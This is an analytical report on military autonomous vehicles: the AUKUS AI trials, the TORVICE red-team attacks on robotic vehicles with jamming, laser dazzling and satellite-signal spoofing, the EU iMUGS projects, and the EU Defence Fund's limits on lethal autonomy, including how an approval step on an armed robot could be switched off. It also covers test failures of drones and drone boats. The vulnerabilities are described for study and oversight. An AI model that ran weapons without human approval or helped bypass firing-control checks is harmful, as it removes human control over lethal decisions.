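In June 2026, 21 teams brought their machines to a Swiss army training area at Thun for the European Land Robot Trial, which Fraunhofer FKIE has organised every two years since 2006. The tasks included reconnaissance, convoy driving, carrying loads and rescuing casualties. The judges saw substantial progress, but no system met all the requirements, according to Fraunhofer FKIE's *ELROB 2026* (2026). Many systems had serious difficulty with woods, narrow passages and moving obstacles.

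An aircraft can avoid almost anything its sensors detect ahead, but a ground vehicle that did the same would rarely leave the road, because its laser scanner also detects tall grass that it could drive through. The scanner can also miss ditches and mud, since it gets few echoes from a hole and a waterlogged field can look firm until the tracks sink in.

Short sight lines limit speed. The distance a vehicle needs to stop is

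d = vt + v² / 2a

where v is its speed, t the time the software takes to react, and a the rate at which the brakes slow it down. With half a second to react and braking of 3 metres per second squared on wet ground, a vehicle needs about 8 metres to stop from 20 kilometres an hour and about 16 metres from 30. If undergrowth limits its view to 10 metres, only the lower speed is safe, but driving slowly gives enemy drones more time to find it. Lieutenant Colonel Sven Bjerke of FFI, Norway's defence research institute, considers UGVs good enough for transport on fixed roads and routes. In FFI's *The European Defence Agency tested unmanned combat vehicles in Norway*, Bjerke locates the difficulty in crossing open terrain, where a vehicle has to find its own way without being exposed for too long.

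Radio links are also worse. On perfectly flat ground, a UGV with a two-metre antenna and a command vehicle with a three-metre one could stay in contact up to about 13 kilometres apart. Hills, buildings and trees usually block the signal at much shorter distances.

Avoiding harm to civilians is the most serious difficulty for an armed ground robot. A commander at sea can sometimes pick an area that ships avoid, but on land people may be in any house, car or field along the route. A camera at waist height may not show them until they are close, and a robot travelling at 20 kilometres an hour covers 30 metres in about five seconds.

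### Upavon, April 2023

The first AUKUS trial of artificial intelligence and autonomy took place in April 2023 at Upavon, an airfield on Salisbury Plain in southern England. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a British government research body, organised it. More than 70 military staff, civilian officials and contractors took part. Drones flew as a group to find and track military vehicles.

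The UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* names two of the drones, the British Blue Bear Ghost and the Australian CT220. It gives a single list of ground vehicles used to test target identification: a Challenger 2 tank, a Warrior armoured vehicle, a Viking UGV, a hired Abbot self-propelled gun and an OT-90, a troop carrier from the former Eastern Bloc. The Abbot and the OT-90 were almost certainly targets, but the Viking could have been a target or a searcher. The ministry names no American vehicle, although EX2 lists US Air Force and US Army research organisations among the participants.

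The partners claimed two firsts: retraining recognition models while the drones were in the air, and running one country's models on another's drones. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) described the mission as intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Neither ministry mentioned a real or simulated attack, or reported that the Viking itself ran a shared model.

The British and Australian announcements do not report how many targets the models found or missed, how often they mistook a civilian vehicle for a military one, how much they improved after retraining, or whether a person checked the new labels. The trial is therefore good evidence that three countries can exchange models during a mission, but not that the models recognise targets well.

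### How soldiers retrain a model in the field

A recognition model contains a large set of numbers, called weights, that turn the pixels of an image into scores such as "tank, 0.9". Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the model's error on images that people have labelled. For each weight w, the step is

new w = old w − η × (change in error per unit change in w)

where η sets the size of the step. Retraining in the field, also called fine-tuning, starts with a model that already works and repeats these steps on a smaller set of new images.

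*Adaptability of Computer Vision at the Tactical Edge* (2023) recommends that soldiers do this as a cycle. If a drone team met a missile carrier that was missing from the model's training data, the cycle would go roughly like this:

1. The operators notice that the model's scores for the carrier are low or keep changing.
2. They collect pictures of the carrier and label them.
3. A computer in the field fine-tunes the model on these pictures.
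4. The team tests the new version on pictures it kept out of the training.
5. It loads the new version onto its drones and can send it to allies.

Militaries want to update these models quickly because an enemy can weld metal cages onto its tanks in an afternoon, and a model trained only on tanks without cages may miss the caged ones until somebody updates it.

But the cycle can also miss mistakes or introduce new ones. Low scores reveal only the errors the model is uncertain about, and a model can give a hay baler a score of 0.95 for "tank". If all 200 new pictures show one carrier in one field, the model may learn to recognise the field instead of the carrier. The model also uses the same weights for every category, so a change that helps it recognise missile carriers can make it worse at recognising ambulances. The team therefore has to retest the old categories as well as test the new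 one, and a few dozen pictures gathered between missions cannot rule out a rare but serious error.

### One ally's images on another's battlefield

A model is most reliable on images that resemble its training data. An OT-90, which is nearly seven metres long, spans about 340 pixels in a picture where each pixel covers two centimetres, but fewer than 70 where each pixel covers ten. A model that has learned to recognise the vehicle by its hatches in one country's sharp pictures may miss it in the coarser pictures from an ally's cheaper camera. Terrain has a similar effect. Pictures from an American desert range show the whole vehicle and its shadow, while in an Estonian forest only half a snow-covered turret may be visible.

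A more dangerous mistake is to recognise the vehicle correctly but get its owner wrong. The OT-90 is a version of the Soviet BMP-1. Poland, a NATO member, has BMP-1s, and both Russia and Ukraine use BMPs in their war. In British or Australian exercises a BMP normally represents the enemy, so engineers there could reasonably label every one as hostile. A model trained on those labels would mark friendly vehicles as targets when operating beside a Polish or Ukrainian unit. More pictures of BMPs would not correct this, because the model already recognises the vehicle and the error is in the label.

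Pooling data helps the systems work with different cameras and on different terrain. Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon's director for trusted AI and autonomy, said in 2024 that the coalition was stronger because it no longer trained its systems "based solely on US operational data" (Australian Department of Defence (2024)).

Sharing models can also spread mistakes. Hugh Jeffrey, an Australian defence official, said the teams at Upavon immediately shared updated models among the three partners. If one team had labelled a recovery vehicle as a rocket launcher, drones from all three countries could have had the error within minutes. Each country could first test an incoming model on its own pictures, but this would reduce the speed that makes sharing attractive.

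### TORVICE

In October 2023, the AUKUS partners tested how robotic vehicles behave under attack. The trial, Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment (TORVICE), took place at the Cultana training area in South Australia. The month comes from a British ministerial answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament.

Britain and the United States provided the vehicles, none of which carried weapons. Some represented autonomous Multi-Domain Launchers, trucks that would fire long-range missiles with nobody in the cab, and others represented UGVs on related missions. According to the Australian Department of Defence, Australian scientists attacked the vehicles with electronic warfare, lasers aimed at their optical sensors, and interference with the signals they used for position and time. The UK government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* adds that the vehicles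 performed many missions, such as scouting a route.

The vehicle types are mostly unknown. Breaking Defense's *AUKUS nations take aim at robotic ground vehicles* (2024) noted that the official statement did not specify them. The caption of a photograph with the article identifies a US Jeep leading two US Raptors, but the British vehicles remain unidentified.

The partners have not published numerical results. The British government said the outcomes would improve the vehicles' resistance to these attacks. US Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024) quotes Sablon as saying that "rigorous red teaming", in which friendly experts play the attacker, had helped find and reduce weaknesses. To judge these claims, an outsider would need to know how many missions the vehicles completed under each kind of attack, how often an operator had to help and what the vehicles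 did when they failed.

A vehicle receiving false satellite signals is safe, though temporarily useless, if it detects that its satellite position disagrees with the movement of its wheels and stops. If it accepts the false position, it could drive into a village. If false signals shift a launcher's estimated position by 200 metres, an unguided rocket will miss by about the same distance. The three governments have not said who would have ordered a launcher to fire or what a launcher would have done with an order it received just before losing contact.

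### A human "AI officer", and then six drones in the rain

The next trial, part of a large US Army-led experiment called Project Convergence, added a simulated attack. The partners reported on it in August 2024. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems*, a British RedKite drone detected the opposing force's positions, and a second drone took detailed pictures to confirm them. The information went to an operations centre, where a uniformed "AI officer" provided human oversight before an Australian XT-8 drone carried out a simulated strike.

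Unlike the reports on Upavon and TORVICE, this account identifies when in the sequence a person was involved. It omits the officer's nationality, how long the decision took and whether the officer approved each target or only the use of the system. In *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*, the UK government promised "context-appropriate meaningful human control". "Context-appropriate" brings the phrase closer to the American standard of appropriate human judgment.

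Sablon also said the partners could collect data, train a model, test it and adapt to unexpected threats in less than ten hours. That is slower than the retraining in flight at Upavon, but it includes testing, so it is a better guide for a commander to when a model will be fit for use.

During Exercise Talisman Sabre in July 2025, the AUKUS partners used their AI on air, land and sea vehicles to detect and delay a mock amphibious landing in Queensland. The Australian Department of Defence says they carried out simulated strikes under the direction of a military headquarters, but it does not name the land vehicles.

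The partners returned to Salisbury Plain for three weeks in March 2026 for the British Army Warfighting Experiment. Soldiers assigned an area to up to six drones at a time, which divided it among themselves, scanned it and sent back pictures. Earlier exercises had used two drones. One Australian operator, Lance Corporal Kai Smith, described the software as "pretty simple AI". The targets were in woodland, and it rained almost continuously. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2026), repeated rounds of identification and confirmation improved the models' ability to find the targets, but the department did not publish the size of the improvement or the results of the final assessed missions.

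The Australian accounts of the 2026 experiment mention drones but no ground robots. In December 2023, the three defence ministers had said they would build this technology into national programmes in 2024. More than two years later, its best-documented use was an experiment, and the shared AI had advanced mainly in aircraft.

### iMUGS and its common architecture

The integrated Modular Unmanned Ground System (iMUGS), which began in 2020, was the European Union's first large attempt at a shared unmanned ground vehicle. It cost €32.6 million, of which the EU paid about 93 per cent, and involved 13 companies and institutes from Estonia, Belgium, Finland, France, Germany, Latvia and Spain (European Commission's *EDIDP* (2022)). Milrem coordinated the project and supplied its tracked THeMIS vehicle, which can carry supplies, a stretcher, sensors or a weapon.

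The partners wanted an architecture rather than a new vehicle. It would let one country's sensor or software work on another's robot, much as A-GRA does for American combat drones. Valpolini describes the architecture's main parts in *The IMUGS I project*.

| Part | What it does | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Command and control | Shows where everyone is and sends out tasks | GMV (Spain), Sol.One (Belgium) |
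| Swarming | Divides a task among the vehicles | Royal Military Academy and dotOcean (Belgium), Insta (Finland) |
| Vehicle autonomy | Follows a route, detects people and vehicles, avoids obstacles | Safran and Nexter (France), Diehl (Germany), Milrem |
| Communications | Connects vehicles and command post by radio and mobile network | Bittium (Finland), LMT (Latvia) |
| Cyber security | Detects intrusions and false satellite-navigation signals | Talgen (Estonia) |

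Safran designed the core of the autonomy software to run on other vehicles with few changes. If an attack makes satellite navigation unreliable, the vehicle can navigate by comparing its sensor readings with a map it updates as it drives.

The project's demonstrations gradually became more ambitious. After demonstrations in Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Belgium, French soldiers used three THeMIS vehicles at Versailles in late 2022 for reconnaissance, resupply and casualty evacuation. The vehicles could follow a person, drive between set points and avoid obstacles, but the companies showed swarming only in video from a simulator.

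The sixth demonstration, at Lehnin in Germany, used the swarming software on real vehicles in a mission to seize a small village. A commander entered the type of mission, the area and the available vehicles into the software, which turned this into orders for three THeMIS vehicles. In an ordinary unit, a lieutenant would have planned this. The vehicles then scouted autonomously. If a vehicle breaks down or runs low on fuel, the software reassigns its tasks to the others. An operator can also take a vehicle out of the swarm, or set areas where the vehicles respond only to commands from the console.

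Kuldar Väärsi, Milrem's chief executive, said one operator could manage 10 to 20 vehicles or more. The demonstration used three, and Milrem sells the vehicles. If each of 15 robots met a fallen tree or a deep ditch every half hour, and the operator needed three minutes to get it past, the operator would have 45 minutes of work every 30 minutes, not counting time spent looking at targets. Väärsi's figure is plausible for open ground but not for the woods at Thun.

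The iMUGS team was more cautious about machine learning than the AUKUS partners. Analysts examined what had happened in exercises and selected what the software should learn, instead of letting it learn automatically, because training has artificial restrictions that could teach it the wrong thing. For example, if soldiers on an exercise always keep to the road for safety, a model could learn that people in the fields are not soldiers. Review by analysts takes longer than retraining at the edge of the battlefield, but it suits a vehicle that spends years in service. The AUKUS method is better suited to a drone unit facing an enemy who changes camouflage every week.

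The project ended with an event in Spain in which two THeMIS vehicles took part, according to GMV's *The European defense project iMUGS ends successfully*. Its success is hard to judge. PESCO's *Integrated Unmanned Ground System (iUGS)* (2025), the closing sheet of the wider project among ten EU states to which iMUGS belonged, lists technical, performance and financial reports as the achievements but gives no measurements from them. The wider project's criteria for success included an architecture that could become a standard for later projects. After a forest trial in Estonia, partly funded through iMUGS, the organisers had a list of areas where the vehicles needed more work, according to Shephard's *Estonian UGV trial demonstrates work done and work to be done*.

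### iMUGS2 and the armed robots in Norway

The EU put iMUGS2, the successor to iMUGS, back by a year, according to Stronell's *'iMUGS II' to be larger and better funded, but delay confirmed*. The EU approved the project in April 2025, and work began that November. Milrem again leads the project, which has a budget of €55 million, nearly €50 million of it from the European Defence Fund. Joint Forces News' *iMUGS Consortium Secures European Funding* (2025) lists 29 partners from 15 countries, including Norway, which is not in the EU. The average budget per partner has fallen from about €2.5 million in iMUGS to €1.9 million, and there are more than twice as many organisations to coordinate.

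iMUGS2 is supposed to produce robots that are ready for combat and affordable, work out how an infantry battalion should use them together with drones, and extend the architecture to older vehicles, including crewed ones that engineers convert. Kemp (2026), in *Trans-European iMUGS2 uncrewed systems programme set for three-day exercise in 2028*, reported in August that the partners plan three major demonstrations, ending with the exercise in Norway, and are already considering an iMUGS3.

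A separate €35.5 million project, Combat Unmanned Ground Systems (CUGS), has tested how well European robots work together. The European Defence Agency runs it with nine countries. In February 2026, the project took armed UGVs to a snow-covered range in Norway for ten days. One was a THeMIS with a remotely operated weapon station and a drone-detecting radar from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. The partners demonstrated parts of a scenario in which small robots attack through a forest and shoot down enemy drones while a larger one supports them with a mortar. In the full scenario, the people in charge sit in an armoured vehicle several kilometres away.

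David Kolden, who coordinated the trial for FFI, described three problems. Some vehicles' interfaces did not match the system that controlled the operation, so engineers had to build "bridges" between them. The partners also understood the same words differently, which caused mistakes even after long discussion. In the days before the demonstration, interference disrupted the radio links, although nobody was jamming them.

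Three years after iMUGS offered an architecture as a possible standard, European companies were still building adapters by hand. Bjerke expects this to continue until manufacturers adopt open standards. The misunderstandings over words could also affect targeting. If one country's engineers use "hostile" for a type of vehicle and another's use it for a vehicle that has opened fire, a shared model could pass every technical test and still mark the wrong targets. FFI described safe firing by a gunner far from the weapon as an unsolved problem, and did not report who approved the shots in Norway.

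### What Ukraine has taught

Ukraine planned to supply its forces with 15,000 ground robots in 2025. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukrainian ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, or about 240 a day. Neither figure shows how many robots reached their destination. Ukrainian units probably learn more in a week about operating ground robots in mud and under jamming than the iMUGS teams learned in all of that project's demonstrations.

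Most of the work is transport. Heavy drones fly supplies part of the way, and UGVs carry them over the last stretch to the front, where a truck would draw attack drones. In mid-2025 the European Defence Agency copied this method near Rome, in the first such trial at EU level. Three companies brought drones and three brought UGVs, among them Arx Robotics of Germany and Piap of Poland (European Defence Agency's *First EU-level OPEX campaign tests UAV and UGV systems in Italy* (2025)). The course included water-filled ditches, according to Euromaidan Press' *Europe just ran its first war game with drones and robots* (2025). Bjerke expects armies to use UGVs for logistics, surveillance and medical support before they use them in combat.

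Bjerke argues that advanced UGVs are too expensive to treat as disposable and so have to work very well. Ukrainian units have often chosen machines they can afford to lose instead. If a simple $15,000 robot makes an average of five trips before an attack drone destroys it, each trip costs $3,000 in lost vehicles. A $300,000 robot would have to survive 100 trips to match that. The expensive robot makes more sense for carrying the wounded, because a breakdown between the lines could kill the passenger.

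Allies have also supplied their own machines to Ukraine. In October 2025 Milrem announced that it would deliver more than 150 THeMIS vehicles there with Dutch funding, 50 times as many as drove at Lehnin. Several other iMUGS2 partners have equipment in Ukraine, and the consortium has promised to use what they learn. More than 50 companies showed UGVs at the Eurosatory arms fair in Paris in June 2026, and Ukrainian firms stood out (Defense Magazine, *War Robots at Eurosatory 2026*, 2026).

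Armed robots are less common, and people still steer most of them. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions north of Kharkiv with only drones and ground robots. Operators controlled the machines remotely, so the attack showed that a unit can keep its infantry out of an assault without letting software choose targets. Jamming is the main pressure to make the vehicles more autonomous. Software that drives the last 200 metres after a link fails would save many supply runs without choosing targets.

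### What the European Defence Fund will not pay for

The European Defence Fund pays for most of iMUGS2. Article 10 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) bars the fund from supporting lethal autonomous weapons that lack "the possibility for meaningful human control" over the choice of targets and the decision to attack them "when carrying out strikes against humans". The article still allows funding for early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

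Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, a report for the campaign group Article 36, calls the Fund's regulation the first binding EU act to address autonomy in weapons explicitly. Its clause on such weapons restricts only what the Fund pays for, so a member state can still use its own money to develop a weapon the clause excludes. An earlier programme funded the first iMUGS project before the clause existed. CUGS, the project with the armed robots, runs under the European Defence Agency, not the Fund.

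The regulation does not define meaningful human control, which broadly means that people can understand and govern how a weapon chooses and attacks its targets. It also does not define "strikes against humans".

Suppose a company asks the Fund to pay for a robot that waits beside a road and, without human approval, fires a missile at any vehicle its software recognises as a Russian tank. The company could argue that the robot strikes a machine and not humans, although a Russian tank usually has a crew of three. The wording gives this argument some support, because the clause already says "lethal", so "against humans" must add something. The Red Cross proposals make a similar distinction, banning autonomous weapons that target people and only restricting the rest.

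The words would also add something if they exempted only strikes on objects with nobody inside, such as missiles, mines and drones. On that reading the robot is ineligible, since its designers know that the missile will kill the crew. This reading is better because otherwise the Fund could pay for a robot that kills three soldiers in a truck but not for one that shoots at the same soldiers after they climb out. The choice of reading matters even more for pickup trucks and cars, which civilians also drive. But the company's argument is still consistent with the text, and a government that wants the robot has a reason to accept it.

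Suppose the robot shoots at soldiers on foot and has a switch between two modes. In one, an operator must approve each shot. In the other, meant for heavy jamming, the robot fires without approval. Read literally, the clause lets the Fund pay for this robot, because the user can choose the first mode and so the robot does not lack "the possibility" of control.

That reading would make the clause almost worthless, because the maker of any autonomous weapon could comply by adding an approval button that the buyer can turn off. The words "when carrying out strikes" support a stricter reading, in which control must be possible during the attack. Every mode in which the robot can fire at people would then have to meet that requirement. The jamming mode does not meet it, since nobody can communicate with the robot while it selects whom to shoot. A mode in which an operator watches and can stop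 each attack might meet it, because the clause requires control rather than approval, but only if the link works and the operator has more than a second or two to react.

Modular design makes even the strict reading hard to enforce. The Fund could pay for software that drives a supply robot and detects pedestrians to avoid hitting them. A government could later use its own money to connect that software to a weapon station and leave out the approval step, and no EU-funded project would have developed the forbidden weapon. The iMUGS control system already lets an operator choose where the vehicles drive autonomously, and a similar setting could apply to a gun.

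The European Commission, which manages the Fund, could make such a conversion harder through its grant agreements. It could require that the firing circuit of any armed robot stay open until a person sends a coded approval, and that no software setting be able to bypass the circuit. A government could still replace the circuit, but it would have to do so deliberately and at its own expense.

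## How reliable the machines are

A firing circuit that stays open until a person sends a code protects against unauthorised shots, but not against a machine that crashes, stops responding to commands or loses its link. In 2025 and 2026, aircraft and boats from five companies failed in these ways in trials or in combat. Engineers corrected several of the faults within days or weeks. Showing that a machine will rarely fail is much harder, because it can take more tests than any programme can run.

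### A wingman with the wrong weight

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, General Atomics' prototype for the US Air Force's wingman programme, crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert. The crash injured nobody but destroyed the aircraft. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), a safety review traced the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

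An autopilot needs both figures to calculate how far to move the control surfaces. If the centre of gravity is further back than the value in the software, a given movement of the tail raises the nose more than intended, and just after take-off the aircraft has little height in which to recover. The company did not give the size or direction of the error in its statement.

Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reported that the autopilot was a new, high-performance design for the prototype. General Atomics changed the software, reviewed the accident jointly with the Air Force, and had the aircraft flying again by 21 May. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*, the autopilot is part of the flight autonomy. The crash is therefore not evidence against the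 mission autonomy.

The Air Force's Colonel Helfrich said the response supported its policy of accepting "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk" (Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*). He has a point, because a crash in testing destroys one prototype, while the same fault in service could ground a fleet. But the policy works only for faults that testing reveals, and the Air Force awarded General Atomics a production contract less than four weeks after the company announced the return to flight.

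### Three drone-boat failures in 2025

In May 2025 the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, endangering other vessels in the exercise, and crews were still towing them ashore at nine the next morning. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, reported that four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration immediately. The sailors also accused Anduril of misguiding the military.

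The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril replied that engineers had fixed the fault before testing resumed and that large integration events are the right place for such problems to appear (Chomsky, *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*).

On 23 June, a support boat was towing another drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. After a preliminary investigation, the Navy blamed an "inadvertent command", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. It did not say whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction. The Navy halted the activity for a safety review and added procedures.

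The third failure happened in July, also off California. One drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Saronic had built one of the boats and BlackSea Technologies the other, according to Reuters, which obtained videos of the crash. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both the capsizing and the collision resulted from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software.

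The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product, and the Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. Reuters did not establish that L3Harris's software caused either accident.

If the anonymous account is right, the weak point was the connection between one company's software and another company's vehicle. Open architectures such as A-GRA and iMUGS deliberately create more of these connections, so their users will have to test what each program does when a message is late, missing or wrong.

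### The HX-2 in Ukraine

Helsing's HX-2 is a 12-kilogram loitering munition, and Germany has paid for thousands of them for Ukraine. Only 25 per cent of the drones launched successfully in frontline tests by a Ukrainian regiment, according to a November 2025 German defence ministry presentation described in Kyiv Post's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed mechanical problems with the catapult.

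Jamming near the front also cut the links between drones and operators, three people told Bloomberg (Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026)). The HX-2 was supposed to have software that would guide it towards the target, find the target by camera and steer the final dive if the link was lost. According to the presentation, the components for all three functions were missing. If so, the failures under jamming are more evidence about the reliability of a remotely controlled drone than of an autonomous one.

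A separate Ukrainian document obtained by the German newspaper Die Welt recorded hits in only five of 14 cases. Militarnyi's *WELT* lists the causes of the failures as unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets, and rigid touch controls that forced operators into risky manoeuvres. Russian air defences were mostly not the cause.

Helsing (2026) rejected Bloomberg's account. The company said the HX-2 had passed its frontline tests and that the unit testing it had asked for more than 1,000 more. It also said the HX-2 had hit all or nearly all of its targets in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. The German ministry said its management had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation.

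Both sets of hit rates could be accurate, because differences in the conditions, the crews or the version of the drone could explain the gap. Luck cannot explain it. If the drone's true hit rate in Ukraine had been 90 per cent, the chance of five hits or fewer in 14 attempts would have been about one in 800,000.

DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) followed a drone crew near Pokrovsk that had picked a day with a good forecast. The motor failed to start at first, the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station, and the crew aborted the flight when cloud made navigation too difficult. The crew hit a truck on a later mission. Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front to judge their performance in war, and that it was adapting them to Russian jamming.

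Later reports are more favourable. At an exercise in Lithuania, the US Army praised the drone's resistance to heavy jamming and used it in place of an American reconnaissance drone that could not cope, according to Die Welt, as relayed by InternetUA. Rozouvan (2026), in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*, reported Helsing's claim of a "100% strike rate" against moving targets, with satellite navigation jammed, during three weeks of European Defence Agency trials in Portugal that autumn. That is an improvement on a flight that ended because of cloud. But the problem Bloomberg's sources described was jamming of the operator's link, which is different from jamming satellite navigation.

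An industry source told Rozouvan that Ukraine had flown thousands of HX-2 missions since October 2025. That is more than enough to calculate a reliable hit rate, but Helsing did not answer when DW asked in April for the current rate.

### Which failures come from autonomy

Undersea failures are harder to investigate because the evidence can be lost with the vehicle. In February 2005 the British research vehicle Autosub2 disappeared under an Antarctic ice shelf. The inquiry had no wreck to examine and could not establish the cause, but considered a loss of power or an unintended abort command most likely. When such a vehicle aborts a mission, it floats up, which allows recovery in open water but traps it under ice. Idling, as the drone boats did in May 2025, is also safe only in some places.

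| Kind of failure | Documented case | Peculiar to autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | HX-2s that could not leave the catapult | No |
| Communications | Jamming of the HX-2's link to its operator | No. Remote control suffers more |
| Navigation | The HX-2 flight that ended because of cloud | Partly. People also get lost, but can often recognise landmarks that software misses |
| Perception | The HX-2 cannot tell whether a target is already destroyed | Yes, if software acts on the picture without a person |
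| Software command | YFQ-42A's wrong weight, the idling boats | Partly. Crewed aircraft have autopilots too, but also a pilot who may be able to take over |
| Operator error | An unspecified human part in the boat accidents | No, though supervising software brings errors of its own |

Most of the documented failures are of kinds familiar to engineers, but with autonomous vehicles nobody is aboard to notice them. In the July 2025 collision, a sailor steering the moving boat would probably have seen the stalled one and turned. Autonomy can also prevent failures, such as those that jamming causes.

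### What a clean test record proves

If a machine has a true chance p of failing in each trial, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would produce such a clean run only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

A machine that completes 150 trials without a failure may still have a true failure rate of about 2 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or more than eight years of testing at ten trials a day. If one trial fails, the number of trials needed rises to about 47,000. A single success, like the Ghost Bat's missile shot, is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent.

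The acceptable failure rate depends on the consequences of the failure. A fleet of 500 wingmen flying 100 sorties each a year makes 50,000 flights. If one flight in 50 ended in a crash, the Air Force would lose 1,000 aircraft in a year, twice its fleet. At one in 10,000, it would lose five aircraft worth $30 million each, which it might accept. It could not accept five attacks a year on airliners, and crash counts from test flights provide almost no information about that risk.

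The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A hundred flights from one runway with the same fuel load are closer to one repeated test than to a hundred independent ones. They would not reveal an autopilot error that appears only when the aircraft carries a missile under one wing.

In November 2026, the German armed forces tested the HX-2 and a rival drone, Stark's Virtus, with live warheads at Meppen. Both passed, but the procurement office did not disclose how many it fired or how many hit (Höller 2026, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*). If it fired 20 of each without a miss, the true miss rate could still be 14 per cent, which is tolerable for a cheap munition. The trials tested the approach to a designated target and the effect of the warhead, so they do not show how often the software would pick out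 the wrong vehicle. Neither drone has completed qualification, though the army plans to start equipping its brigade in Lithuania in 2027.

The Ukrainian sample is also small, and five hits in 14 attempts are consistent with a true hit rate from about 13 to 65 per cent. The unit's senior sergeant told DW that Helsing's earlier drone, the HF-1, now hits more than half its targets around Pokrovsk after a poor start. Nobody can be sure from these numbers alone that the HX-2 was worse.

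### What simulation adds and misses

No one will fly 30,000 test sorties with a new jet, so engineers supplement real flights with simulated ones. In software-in-the-loop testing, the vehicle's real software runs on an ordinary computer and receives simulated sensor readings. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds the vehicle's own computer and perhaps its radios or control motors. With either method, engineers can repeat an attack thousands of times with different weather, positions and faults, including situations too dangerous to stage with real aircraft.

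The Pentagon's independent test authority is the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, part of its fiscal 2025 report, calls for investment in a "credible synthetic range capability" that supports both kinds of testing for autonomous systems. Making a simulation credible is difficult, because a million simulated flights without a failure establish a failure rate below three in a million only inside the simulator. A simulated YFQ-42A would have flown perfectly if engineers had entered the same wrong centre of gravity into both its autopilot and the simulator.

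Engineers also have to model the enemy. DOT&E warns that adversaries are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can produce validated models of them. It reports that recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two validated threat models available for operational tests. Russian jammers also change faster than such models are produced. Simulation is therefore better at finding faults than at proving that none remain. Live trials should be run in the conditions where the simulator is most likely to be wrong, because a mismatch there casts doubt on all the simulated results for similar conditions.

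### Why each update reopens the question

Strictly, a test record applies only to the version of the software that was tested. If developers release a version every month and fly each one 50 times without a failure, they can only show that each version's failure rate is below about 6 per cent, however many years the programme has run. Earlier flights still provide some evidence if the change is small and engineers can show which functions it does not affect. They can show this more easily for a corrected weight table than for a retrained recognition model.

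But banning updates would be worse. Anduril says that a routine check of its Altius drone, the type that Ghost Shark has launched, found a software fault that made the launch tube recoil dangerously. It says that engineers fixed the fault and Altius flew successfully two days later. Chomsky reports that an Altius had also fallen out of control from 2.4 kilometres over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The company says that Altius and its Ghost helicopter drone both struggled at first against jamming in Ukraine, where many drones hit their targets only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that Ghost improved after a substantial redesign.

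Anduril quotes the view that an 85 per cent solution today is better than a perfect one that arrives too late. For a munition, that argument is persuasive if the other 15 per cent land in an empty field, but much less so if some of them hit the wrong target.

A workable compromise is to keep a fixed set of past failures, run every new version against them in simulation, and flight-test the cases where the results change. This catches known faults that return. Finding new faults still takes flying hours, and frequent updates limit how many each version gets.

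### Who has the capacity to test

In May 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, to drop functions that the law does not require and to cut its civilian staff. The office lost nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The remaining staff took on more programmes, some in unfamiliar areas of warfare, and the magazine quoted a warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

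The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gave the warning in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The report concluded that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but had reduced the capacity for oversight and left the staff with more work than they could handle.

Programmes on the Pentagon's fast track, which skips some of the usual purchasing steps, are especially exposed. DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). After the cuts, GAO asked whether Congress needed an explicit requirement to ensure that the office oversees these programmes. GAO's earlier audit, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), concluded that the Pentagon needed to update its policies to support its plans for modern testing.

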